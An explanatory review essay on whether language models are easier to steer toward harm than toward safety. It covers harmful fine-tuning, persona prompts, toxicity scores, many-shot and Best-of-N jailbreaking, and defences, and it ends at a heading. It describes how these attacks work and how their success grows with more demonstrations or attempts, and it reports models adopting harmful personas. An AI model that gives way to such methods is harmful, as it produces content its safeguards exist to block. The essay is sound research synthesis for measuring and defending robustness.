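# Why language models seem easier to push toward harm than away from it

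## What it means for one direction to be easier

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When developers turn such a model into a chatbot, they also train it to decline harmful requests. Removing this safety training seems to take far fewer examples than adding it. Researchers undid much of it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). By comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) bases its experiments on an open training recipe that the research institute Ai2 wrote for one of its small models. The recipe has 866,138 example conversations and 378,301 pairs of better and worse answers. Only part of this data concerns safety, but 14,534 of the pairs reuse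 a safety prompt word for word.

The gap between ten examples and fourteen thousand suggests a *directional asymmetry*, which is a difference in effort or size between a push toward harm and a comparable push toward safety, from a stated starting point. These two pushes may not be comparable, though, because the ten examples only had to get a model to answer whatever people ask, while the thousands had to teach it which requests to answer and which to decline.

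### Training and measurement

Training starts with *pretraining*. An algorithm runs the model on a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of each actual next token. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to a smaller set of prompts with good responses. These sets are still large. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) describes the recent Olmo models' set, which has about 2.15 million examples. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers from people's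 choices between them, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the scoring model and adjusts the language model's weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In this scheme, the preferred answer can be a *refusal*, a response that declines a harmful request. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used a refusal as the preferred answer and the model's own ordinary reply as the rejected one. Swapping the labels trains a model toward harm by the same method, as *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did on purpose. Anyone with the weights can do this with little computing power, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

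Most studies report an *attack success rate*: the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. A judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as compliance. Some studies also report *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that supervised fine-tuning amounts to shrinking the KL divergence between the training data and the model. KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence between a model that is harmful 2% of the time and one that is harmful 50% of the time is 0.60 in one order and 1.27 in the other (with natural logarithms). Anyone who uses it to compare two directions has to fix the order first.

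### Four senses of "easier"

A model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has little room to become safer but a lot of room to become worse. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, call this room the steering capacity. They ask a model yes-or-no questions about a personality trait, then measure how far its ordinary answers are from those of a model that always takes one side. On openness, one small Microsoft model was so close to the end of the scale that no prompt could have moved it much further in that direction.

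Miehling and colleagues measure *steerability* (how far behaviour moves in response to a given push) by dividing the distance a prompt moves the model by the full width of the scale. A model that starts nine-tenths of the way up can therefore score at most about 0.1 upward and about 0.9 downward, even if a single sentence moves it all the way in either direction. The researchers attribute the limits they found to both skewed baselines and a separate resistance to steering, but the index alone cannot distinguish the two.

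Researchers measure how easily a model moves in one direction by counting the examples, tokens or training steps needed or, for prompts, the number of steering statements. The count depends heavily on the target behavior. A push toward refusal can also take very little training, but teaching a model to refuse only harmful requests is harder. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), researchers trained five models only on refusals, and refusal of harmful requests reached its ceiling within a few steps. But three of the models were refusing more than 80% of *harmless* requests by step 10, and the other two by step 30. Mixing in helpful examples partly fixed this, but the right mixture differed from model to model, and the selected versions still refused 14% to 23% of harmless requests while refusing 90% to 93% of harmful ones.

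**How long the new state lasts.** A state that takes little training to reach can take just as little to undo. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples lost their safe behaviour faster at first. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found quick reversals in the opposite direction too. A few steps of training on benign responses removed most of the bad behaviour from earlier training. They also found that a model returns faster to a state it has been in before, even from the same measured score. Two models with identical refusal rates may therefore differ in how much training it takes to make them harmful.

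A model counts as safe only if every answer is safe, so a single harmful answer is enough to label it harmful. This makes the "harmful" label easier to get, even before anyone has pushed the model in either direction.

### Two worked examples

A model that is rarely harmful has more room to get worse than to get better, which distorts comparisons between the two directions when they are measured in percentage points. The *log-odds* of a probability p, log(p/(1−p)), avoid this limit because they run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at 50%, so there is always room for a push of a given size in either direction. A model that is harmful 2% of the time has log-odds of about −3.9. A push of 2 toward harm moves it to −1.9, or 13%, while a push of 2 toward safety moves it to −5.9, or 0.3%. The pushes are equal in log-odds, but the first adds 11 percentage points and the second removes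 less than 2.

| Harmful at the start | After a push of 2 toward harm | After a push of 2 toward safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

The asymmetry disappears at 50% and reverses at 98%, where the same arithmetic makes a thoroughly harmful model look easier to improve than to worsen. Nearly every attack study starts from a safety-trained model, and therefore near the top of this table.

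There is decent evidence that log-odds is the right scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B prompts with up to 128 examples of a persona, such as psychopathy, while also shifting the model's internal activations by varying amounts. The two effects added up in log-odds. The probability of persona-matching answers followed an S-shaped curve, steepest near 50%, and a formula based on this idea predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. Huang and colleagues derive a similar result for fine-tuning. To a first approximation, any change in the rate of safe responses includes a factor of p(1−p), where p is the current rate. That factor is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 2%, so the same small push moves the rate about thirteen times as far at 50% as at 2%.

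Log-odds is only one way to measure the size of a push, and other measures give different results. In KL divergence from the starting model, the move from 2% up to 13% is about twelve times as large as the move from 2% down to 0.3%. If both pushes are limited to the smaller divergence, the upward push reaches only about 4.5%. The rise is then 2.5 percentage points and the fall is 1.7, so most of the apparent asymmetry disappears.

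The other example concerns the counting rule. If a model fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then it fails at least once in K tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that gives an unsafe answer 0.2% of the time has about an 86% chance of giving at least one in 1,000 tries. A model that gives a safe answer only 0.2% of the time has the same chance of giving at least one safe answer in 1,000 tries, but nobody would call it safe for that reason.

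In real tests, drawing more answers per request can raise an attack's measured success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without using any trick. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 answers per request at ordinary settings, one of the three, a language model that rates how specific and convincing an answer is, found at least one success for half of the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, trace a well-known ranking of attacks to this effect. One method scored 89% with 392 answers per request, while its rival scored 31% with one. Even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

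*The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that a stricter rule, which counts an attack only when it succeeds repeatedly, can instead sharply lower the measured success rate without any change in the attack.

The 86% figure assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same failure rate. Suppose instead that the 0.2% average came from one request in a hundred that fails 20% of the time, while the other 99 never fail. Then repeating a randomly chosen request 1,000 times would have only about a 1% chance of producing any failure. Llama 2's even split over 100 answers suggests that requests may differ in this way.

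### What a fair two-way test needs

A fair test starts with a model that scores near 50% on whatever measure the test uses. Safety-trained models rarely score near 50% on plainly harmful requests, so a researcher has to use borderline requests or a different model. Huang and colleagues started with base models and briefly trained them to follow instructions. They left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety measurements because its released version already included some safety alignment. When they compared retraining speeds, they also matched the models' starting scores.

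The training data for the two directions should also match in the number, length and kind of examples. Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few studies that train models in both directions, but their datasets did not match. Thirteen harmful examples were enough to compromise three of their four models, while *re-alignment* (training a model back to safe behaviour) with sets of 500 and 950 examples only partly worked. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the harmful set offered a clear contrast between specific harmful answers and formulaic refusals, whereas the preferred answer in the re-alignment sets was merely the more benign of two. Their results show what an attacker and a defender with those particular datasets can expect, but not which direction is easier when the data are alike. The variety of the data matters as well. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that learned safety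 from narrow, repetitive data lost it faster than models that had reached the same score on diverse data.

Pushes toward and away from harm should use the same number of training steps, learning rate and number of trainable weights, or the same prompt length if the model is pushed by prompting. Their targets should also be comparable. The opposite of "answer everything" is "refuse everything", and declining harmful requests while staying useful is a harder target than either.

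Finally, both directions need the same measure, with the same number of tries and a judge that errs equally often on both kinds of model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reading of an imperfect judge as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Near the floor, the second term takes over. With a true rate of 0.2%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 1% of safe ones will report 1.2%, six times too high. At a true rate of 50% the same judge reports 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

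Even if a fair test showed that a model is easier to push in one direction, that direction might be compliance rather than harm. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers trained a safety-trained model to answer harmless requests that it had tended to refuse. Compliance with harmful requests rose, although the training data contained nothing harmful. A model may also still recognise a request as harmful while answering it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) takes this distinction between recognising harm and refusing from earlier work.

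Ji and colleagues instead claim that further training pulls a model back toward its base model. They saw this in film reviews as well as in safety. Models trained to write positive reviews reverted quickly after a little training on negative ones, even though negative reviews aren't harmful. The claim that models are pulled toward harm is separate and stronger. It predicts that harmful states should persist better under further training than safe ones, and the quick recoveries that Huang and colleagues saw are evidence against it, at least in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two claims are hard to tell apart on harmful requests, because a typical base model has had no training to refuse and will often comply. They make different predictions when the base model's own behaviour is mild, because a pull toward the base model would then make a harmful model safer.

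## Prompts and personas that raise or lower toxicity

Prompting is the easiest way to change a model's behavior because it changes only the input text, not the weights. The first large measurements of how prompts affect toxicity came before safety-trained chatbots, so they show the behavior of base models, which have no refusal training.

### Base models and mild prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt for the model to continue. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

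Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, continued each prompt 25 times. After a non-toxic prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60% across the models and was 48% for GPT-2. Because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough to count, GPT-2's rate for a single continuation could be as low as 2.6%.

More than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must also have been the openings of toxic sentences. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were. A base model that gives these openings toxic endings, like those in the original web text, is doing what pretraining trained it to do.

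Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the 48% only to 43%. Boosting words associated with non-toxic text lowered it to 39%, and further pretraining on non-toxic web pages lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes, scored 17%, but it was so slow that the researchers drew only ten continuations per prompt. With 25, the figure could have been as high as 37%. On 327 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9, with or without these measures.

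For comparison, GPT-2 was also trained on the toxic part of the same collection of web pages. This is close to a fair two-way test, because the model had no safety training, started near the middle of this measure at 48%, and went through the same procedure both times. Toxic text raised the figure to 77%, and non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. These shifts are nearly equal in log-odds, at +1.3 and −1.1.

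Which push had the larger effect depended on the prompt. After toxic prompts, the push toward safety did, lowering toxicity from 88% to 59%, while the push toward toxicity raised it to 96%. With no prompt, the push toward toxicity had the larger effect. It raised the rate per continuation from about 1.6% to 10%, while the push toward safety lowered it to 0.4%, changes of +1.9 and −1.5 in log-odds. Gehman and colleagues' own results in both directions give little support, at least for a small model from 2019, to their suggestion that toxic examples might be more salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn.

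### ChatGPT as a good or a bad person

In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues tested how much a persona could change the toxicity of ChatGPT's output, even though the model already had safety training (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023). They assigned it one of 90 personas through the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer sets before the conversation. Most of the personas were historical figures, twelve were common names, and nine were only descriptions, such as "a good person".

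The researchers then asked the model to say something, usually something bad, about each of 123 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. They drew five answers per subject and kept the highest Perspective score. They also measured the probability of responding, which is how often the model answered instead of declining. In a separate test, the model continued each of 2,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* once per persona.

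| Persona | Toxicity, worst of five answers | Probability of responding | Toxicity, single continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The bad persona raised toxicity by 51 points, while the good persona lowered it by 5. Some of this tenfold gap is because the starting score was low and had little room to fall. In log-odds, the shifts are about +2.6 and −0.7, which is still a roughly fourfold gap.

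Two design choices in the main test also biased it toward finding harm. The questions asked for something bad, so the bad persona agreed with the user while the good persona had to work against the request. The score was the worst of five answers, so a persona that is only occasionally nasty looks nasty most of the time. The single-continuation test had neither problem, yet the bad persona still raised the score by 2.0 in log-odds while the good persona didn't change it. The classifier may miss some improvement near the bottom of its scale, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

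The researchers also tried adding one word to the question. Toxicity was 0.17 when they asked for "something" about a subject, 0.13 for "something good" and 0.28 for "something bad". These two additions are about as well matched as prompts can be, but "bad" still raised toxicity about twice as much in log-odds as "good" lowered it (+0.6 against −0.3).

Almost any persona raised the probability of responding. "A normal person" nearly tripled it, and speaking as Nelson Mandela took it to 0.42. Even "a good person" answered slightly more often than ChatGPT with no persona, though in milder words. Playing a character seems to have weakened refusal whatever the character was like. Part of the apparent push toward harm is therefore a push toward compliance, and the "bad person" instruction then determined what the model said when it complied.

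*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a second assessment from the same year, found weaker effects. The researchers gave an early version of GPT-4 twenty requests for insults. With no role in the system prompt, the answers averaged 0.54 for toxicity. Five roles picked at random from a public dataset lowered the average to 0.39, while five foul-mouthed film and television characters raised it only to 0.58. From the no-role average, which was near the middle of the scale, the shift toward safety was larger (−0.6 against +0.2 in log-odds). On ten ordinary requests, the foul-mouthed characters raised toxicity only from 0.10 to 0.13. The researchers concluded that the request matters more than the role.

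This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because each group had only five roles and none was as blunt as "a bad person". But it suggests that a prompt changes little, in either direction, when it asks for what the model would do anyway, which may explain the earlier result. A foul-mouthed role adds little when the user has already asked for an insult, just as "a good person" adds little to an assistant whose developers have already trained it to be polite.

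### Measuring both directions from a known baseline

Miehling and colleagues built their steerability index to take this starting point into account. For each of 32 traits, they wrote two kinds of system prompt, one listing principles that fit the trait and one listing principles that oppose it. The number of principles, k, is the *steering budget*. Written out, their index for either direction is

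γ = (distance to the target end before the prompt − distance after it) / distance between the two ends

The index is negative if the prompt moves the model the wrong way. Larger budgets usually moved the six models further, and the more advanced models levelled off after fewer statements.

The models generally moved further in the negative direction, meaning toward less of a trait. With one statement, Meta's Llama-3-8B had an average index of 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. Whether less of a trait means more harm depends on the trait, since a less agreeable model is nastier but a less psychopathic one is kinder.

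The baseline could also explain most of this gap, because the index measures change from the starting point without correcting for how much room the model has to move in each direction. Without steering, Llama-3-8B's answers averaged about 0.75 across the 32 traits, which leaves three times as much room below as above. The model moved about two and a half times as far down as up, which gives no sign that it was easier to push down than the available room would predict. This is only a rough check, because the two averages don't cover exactly the same traits.

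Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, got around the problem by looking at cases where the model starts in the middle. One of their tasks is a triage problem, in which a model must choose which of two groups to save from death, such as some young people or some old people. They asked each question plainly, then with a cue in favour of group A, then with the same cue in favour of group B. A cue might be a sentence about what the user prefers, a claim about a survey, or three examples of earlier choices. They measured each effect in log-odds:

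s(A) = log-odds of choosing A with the cue for A − log-odds of choosing A with no cue

asymmetry = s(B) − s(A)

They call a case baseline-neutral if the model's plain answers don't differ detectably from 50%. In the triage task, 44.4% of these cases had a significant asymmetry, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was 39.3% on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and 8.8% on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts in which neutrality is harder to define. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43.0%, 28.6% and 3.4%.

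Unequal steerability is common on two of the three tasks even when the model has equal room to move in either direction. The strength of a model's initial preference also explained only about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, a model with a strong preference tended to be easier to push away from it, but on triage the relationship was reversed.

The results on saving the young or the old are about asymmetry in general, not about harm, because neither choice is the harmful one. The clearest case with a better and a worse direction comes from BBQ questions that link negative traits to poor people. On these questions, the models gave the stereotyped answer 68% of the time and were much easier to steer away from the stereotype than further into it.

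Some cues also backfired, with 17.7% of the significant effects on triage and 10.5% of those on BBQ going against the cue. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, 73% of the significant BBQ effects went against the cue. In the triage runs with reasoning on, the models' written reasoning often cited fairness or discrimination as the reason for a backfire. Two cues that differ by one word can therefore push a model very differently, because it may resist "favour the rich" but not "favour the poor". This also limits what the one-word comparison in ChatGPT can show.

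### Two-way and long-running tests on newer models

The most direct recent test of pushing models both toward harm and away from it is HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025. It has 800 scenarios, according to the technology news site Built In, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The group tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, once with no special instructions, once with instructions to prioritise eight humane principles and once with instructions to disregard them. Scores ran from −1 to 1.

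All 15 models improved under the humane instructions, by an average of 16%, according to the news site ForkLog. Under the opposite instructions, 10 of the 15 went from prosocial to harmful behaviour. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained prosocial.

The size of this apparent asymmetry is hard to judge because one figure is an average gain and the other is the number of models that crossed a line. The models also had more room to fall than to rise. In HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?*, all 14 models had default scores above 0.5, and a model at 0.5 can rise by 0.5 but fall by 1.5. The differences between models under the same hostile instruction are more informative. Whatever makes models easy to push toward harm, some developers had largely blocked this particular method by late 2025.

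A persona's push toward harm can fade during a long conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Reani, Zhang and Tian ran DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash through 100 scripted dialogues of 100 turns each. A sarcastic persona raised harm ratings by 1.9 to 2.8 points on a seven-point scale over the first 33 turns. By the end, most of that rise had disappeared in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but it had barely changed in Gemini.

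A drift back toward default behaviour fits both the fading and the results for a cold persona, which avoided warmth and empathy without being hostile. The same models drifted away from that persona too, becoming warmer, as they are by default. A pull toward safety could explain the fading, but it explains the cold persona result less well because that persona wasn't hostile. The test included no persona kinder than the default, so it didn't show whether improvements also fade.

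Reani and colleagues also tried an openly harmful persona. Gemini adopted it in all 100 trials, and GPT-4o-mini refused it in all 100. DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error every time, which may be due to a filter around the model rather than the model itself.

A persona's ability to push a model toward harm is also limited. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to social surveys with those of real respondents and found that the models leaned slightly toward the kinder or more socially approved answer. The study then rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm, and tested them on three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These malicious personas never pushed the answers below the human average on social desirability, helping others or aversion to harm, and sometimes made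 them slightly kinder.

That is hard to reconcile with a general readiness to turn harmful, since the models started only a little above the human average. The task may partly explain it. "A bad person" suggests a caricature, which is easy to write in free text, while a survey requires the moderate choices of a somewhat selfish respondent. The ease of producing toxic text doesn't carry over to every measure of harmful character.

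### What prompting can and cannot show

Prompting experiments can show which behaviours a short instruction brings out of a finished model, and how this differs between models. There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT in 2023 really was easier to push toward toxicity than away from it, since the asymmetry remains when measured in log-odds or with single samples. The evidence for language models in general is much weaker, because the direction and size of the asymmetry vary with the task, the model and the starting point.

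Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm. Perspective scores rude language, so a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous request would pass as safe, while an insult that a novelist asked for would count as a failure.

Researchers also can't use prompts to measure how much training it would take to make a behaviour the default, or to find out where the existing default came from. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, they have to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Li and colleagues compared survey answers from the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, without the malicious personas. Post-training made the answers more benevolent at four of the five sizes they tested. A kind persona therefore pushes such a model further in the direction post-training already moved it, while a malicious one pushes it back. Testing both personas on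 the base model as well would show how much of the difference between their effects comes from post-training.

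## Many examples in one prompt, and many attempts

A prompt can give a model a persona to play, and it can also show the behaviour through examples for the model to continue. Language models pick up patterns from such examples without any change to their weights, an ability known as *in-context learning*. Given several English words paired with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word, even without being asked. Researchers call each example a *demonstration* or a *shot*.

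### How demonstrations of compliance add up

*Many-shot jailbreaking* uses in-context learning to get around safety training. The prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers harmful requests, followed by a new request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), soon after developers had greatly extended the amount of text a model can read at once (its *context window*). The attack failed on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough for it to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4.

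A success rate near zero can hide a lot of movement. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, even if it almost never gave that answer. They reported it as a negative log-likelihood, −log P, which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.1%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for certainty. Its average fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

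−log P(harmful answer) = C n^(−α) + K

K is a floor that the curve never drops below, however long the prompt. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's *intercept*, the height at which it starts, and so how improbable the harmful answer is with few demonstrations. The exponent α sets the *slope*, or how quickly more demonstrations raise that answer's probability.

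The two parameters matter very differently to an attacker. With K at zero, reaching a probability of 50% takes (C/0.69)^(1/α) demonstrations. Here are some invented values:

| Model | C | α | Probability after one demonstration | Demonstrations needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 133 |
| C doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001% | 533 |
| α halved | 8 | 0.25 | 0.03% | about 17,700 |

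Doubling C makes the model look about 3,000 times safer in a test with one demonstration, but an attacker then needs only four times as many demonstrations. Halving α doesn't change the result of that test, but it means the long attack needs more than a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, mostly raised the intercept. It didn't flatten the slope or change K much. They then trained models to give harmless answers to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them on prompts with more demonstrations. Again, only the intercept changed, so an attacker could offset the training by adding more demonstrations.

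None of this seems specific to harm. The same kind of power law described how models learned to answer trivia, logic and common-sense questions from examples, and on many tasks larger models learned faster. A defence that stopped models from learning harmful patterns in a prompt might therefore also stop them from learning useful ones.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a different formula with a clearer interpretation. They treat the model as a Bayesian learner that works out which of several behaviours produced the text so far. It has a prior probability for each behaviour, and each demonstration shifts the odds. With only two behaviours, their formula implies

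log-odds of harmful behaviour = prior log-odds + n log r

where r is the factor by which one demonstration multiplies the odds. Suppose r is 2. A model with a prior of 0.1% reaches even odds after about ten demonstrations. If safety training cuts the prior a thousandfold, to one in a million, it takes about 20.

Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior of harmful behaviour but not how well the model learned it from examples. Their formula isn't clearly better than a power law in general. It extrapolated somewhat better in small models trained on artificial data (an error of 0.049 against 0.062), but the two fitted about equally well after fine-tuning. In both formulas, though, ordinary safety training mostly changes the starting point. Behavior Expectation Bounds, a theoretical framework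 from 2023, also assumes Bayesian inference, and it implies that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a model is capable of.

### Whether training can flatten the slope

A later study did change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried two defences. The first was to strip the user's text of the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, so that an attacker has to use imitations. The second was further training on about 4,000 examples, which included long attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that require in-context learning.

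The table gives the share of responses that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate after the longest attack that reliably fitted. That attack used 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests.

| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
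| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Stripping the markers was enough for harmful requests but left the slope for insults unchanged. Training brought the slope for insults to about zero. On the first set of harmful requests, training on top of stripping reduced the slope by about 40%. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an attack on that set would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, four times as much text as fits in the model's context window.

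On the second set, the trained model's slope even changed sign, so more demonstrations of harm made a harmful answer slightly less likely. Training had apparently made the model more likely to refuse after a run of such demonstrations. The effect of a demonstration therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the demonstration's content.

The training did little harm to ordinary use. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests, did equally well on a task that it could learn only from examples, and scored 7.73 instead of 7.85 on a standard conversation test, a difference well within chance. But when the judge compared the two models' replies in long, harmless conversations, it chose the original model's about 53% of the time and the trained model's about 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change of style, since the judge found both models' replies equally appropriate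 when it rated them one at a time.

They attribute their better result to the imitation markers in their training data, without which the training didn't generalise. The length of the attacks may also matter. Their training attacks had up to 49 or 65 demonstrations, depending on the set, and their test attacks had at most 48, so they never tested the model on attacks longer than those it had trained on. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested on attacks with up to 30. The newer study shows that training can flatten the slope within the range of lengths it covers, but not whether the slope stays flat for longer attacks.

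Evidence on later models is patchier. *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent rise in success with more demonstrations on open models of about 8 billion parameters, possibly because they make poor use of long inputs. Longer reasoning can also protect reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems along with a block of text that the models were supposed to ignore, which contained many demonstrations of wrong answers. The longer the models reasoned, the less often the demonstrations misled them, although nobody had trained them against this attack. Results on harmful requests were mixed, partly because attackers could find wordings for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*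 (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust.

OpenAI's later o3 was still vulnerable to long inputs. In initial experiments for *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), it refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came inside a long history of earlier steps. That history isn't a set of demonstrations, so we can't infer much about the slope from this result. None of these studies fits an intercept and slope to a leading model from 2026.

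### Demonstrations of safe behaviour

Under the Bayesian formula, a refusal should lower the odds of harmful behaviour by the same factor that an equally informative demonstration of compliance raises them. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) tested one to 20 harmful demonstrations as an attack and one or two refusals as a defence. Its theory predicts that the defence needs fewer examples than the attack when harmful behaviour starts out improbable.

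That prediction again concerns the starting point. For the model with a 0.1% prior and an r of 2, ten harmful demonstrations raise the probability to about 50%, and two refusals then lower it to about 20%. Twenty harmful demonstrations raise it to 99.9%, and two refusals then lower it only to 99.6%. The refusals look like a good defence against a short attack and useless against a long one, even though each refusal exactly cancels one harmful demonstration in both cases.

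Anil and colleagues tested the same defence against 205 harmful demonstrations. Refusals at the start of the prompt cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, a shift of −0.3 in log-odds. A written warning before and after the prompt cut it from 61% to 2%, a shift of −4.3. The warning therefore reversed most of the demonstrations' effect. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

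They also came close to a two-way comparison of long prompts. While training models to resist the attack, they tracked how much harmful demonstrations increased harmful answers and how much harmless demonstrations increased harmless ones. By the end of training, the harmful demonstrations worked about as well as before, but the harmless ones no longer helped. This difference between the two directions is real, but it can be explained without any special attraction to harm. The model had already learned to give the harmless answers without examples, so the examples had no further effect. A fairer test would give harmless demonstrations to a model that usually complies with harmful requests and count how many it takes to restore refusal.

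An attacker also has a practical advantage unrelated to how the model learns. The attacker needs a long prompt only when attacking, whereas a developer who relies on safe demonstrations has to add them to every conversation.

### Repeated attempts

Demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer, but an attacker can also succeed when that probability is low by trying many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, with small random changes, and counted a request as a success if any response was harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With 100 varied attempts, the rate rose to 41%. With 10,000, it was 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4o.

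The success rate over N attempts roughly followed another power law:

−log(success rate) = a N^(−b)

The two later figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so making a hundred times as many attempts divides −log(success rate) by about 3.6. If the law continued to hold, a million attempts would bring the success rate to about 93%. Models often had similar values of b but very different values of a. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

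Most of these successes were hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent a prompt that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Still, over 500 attempts, random changes to the request produced several times as many successes as repeating it unchanged. The changes helped the attacker find versions that the model refuses less reliably.

The two methods also work together. With harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. Demonstrations raise the chance of success on each try, and under the counting rule even a modest rise greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

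### Why the success rate rises so slowly

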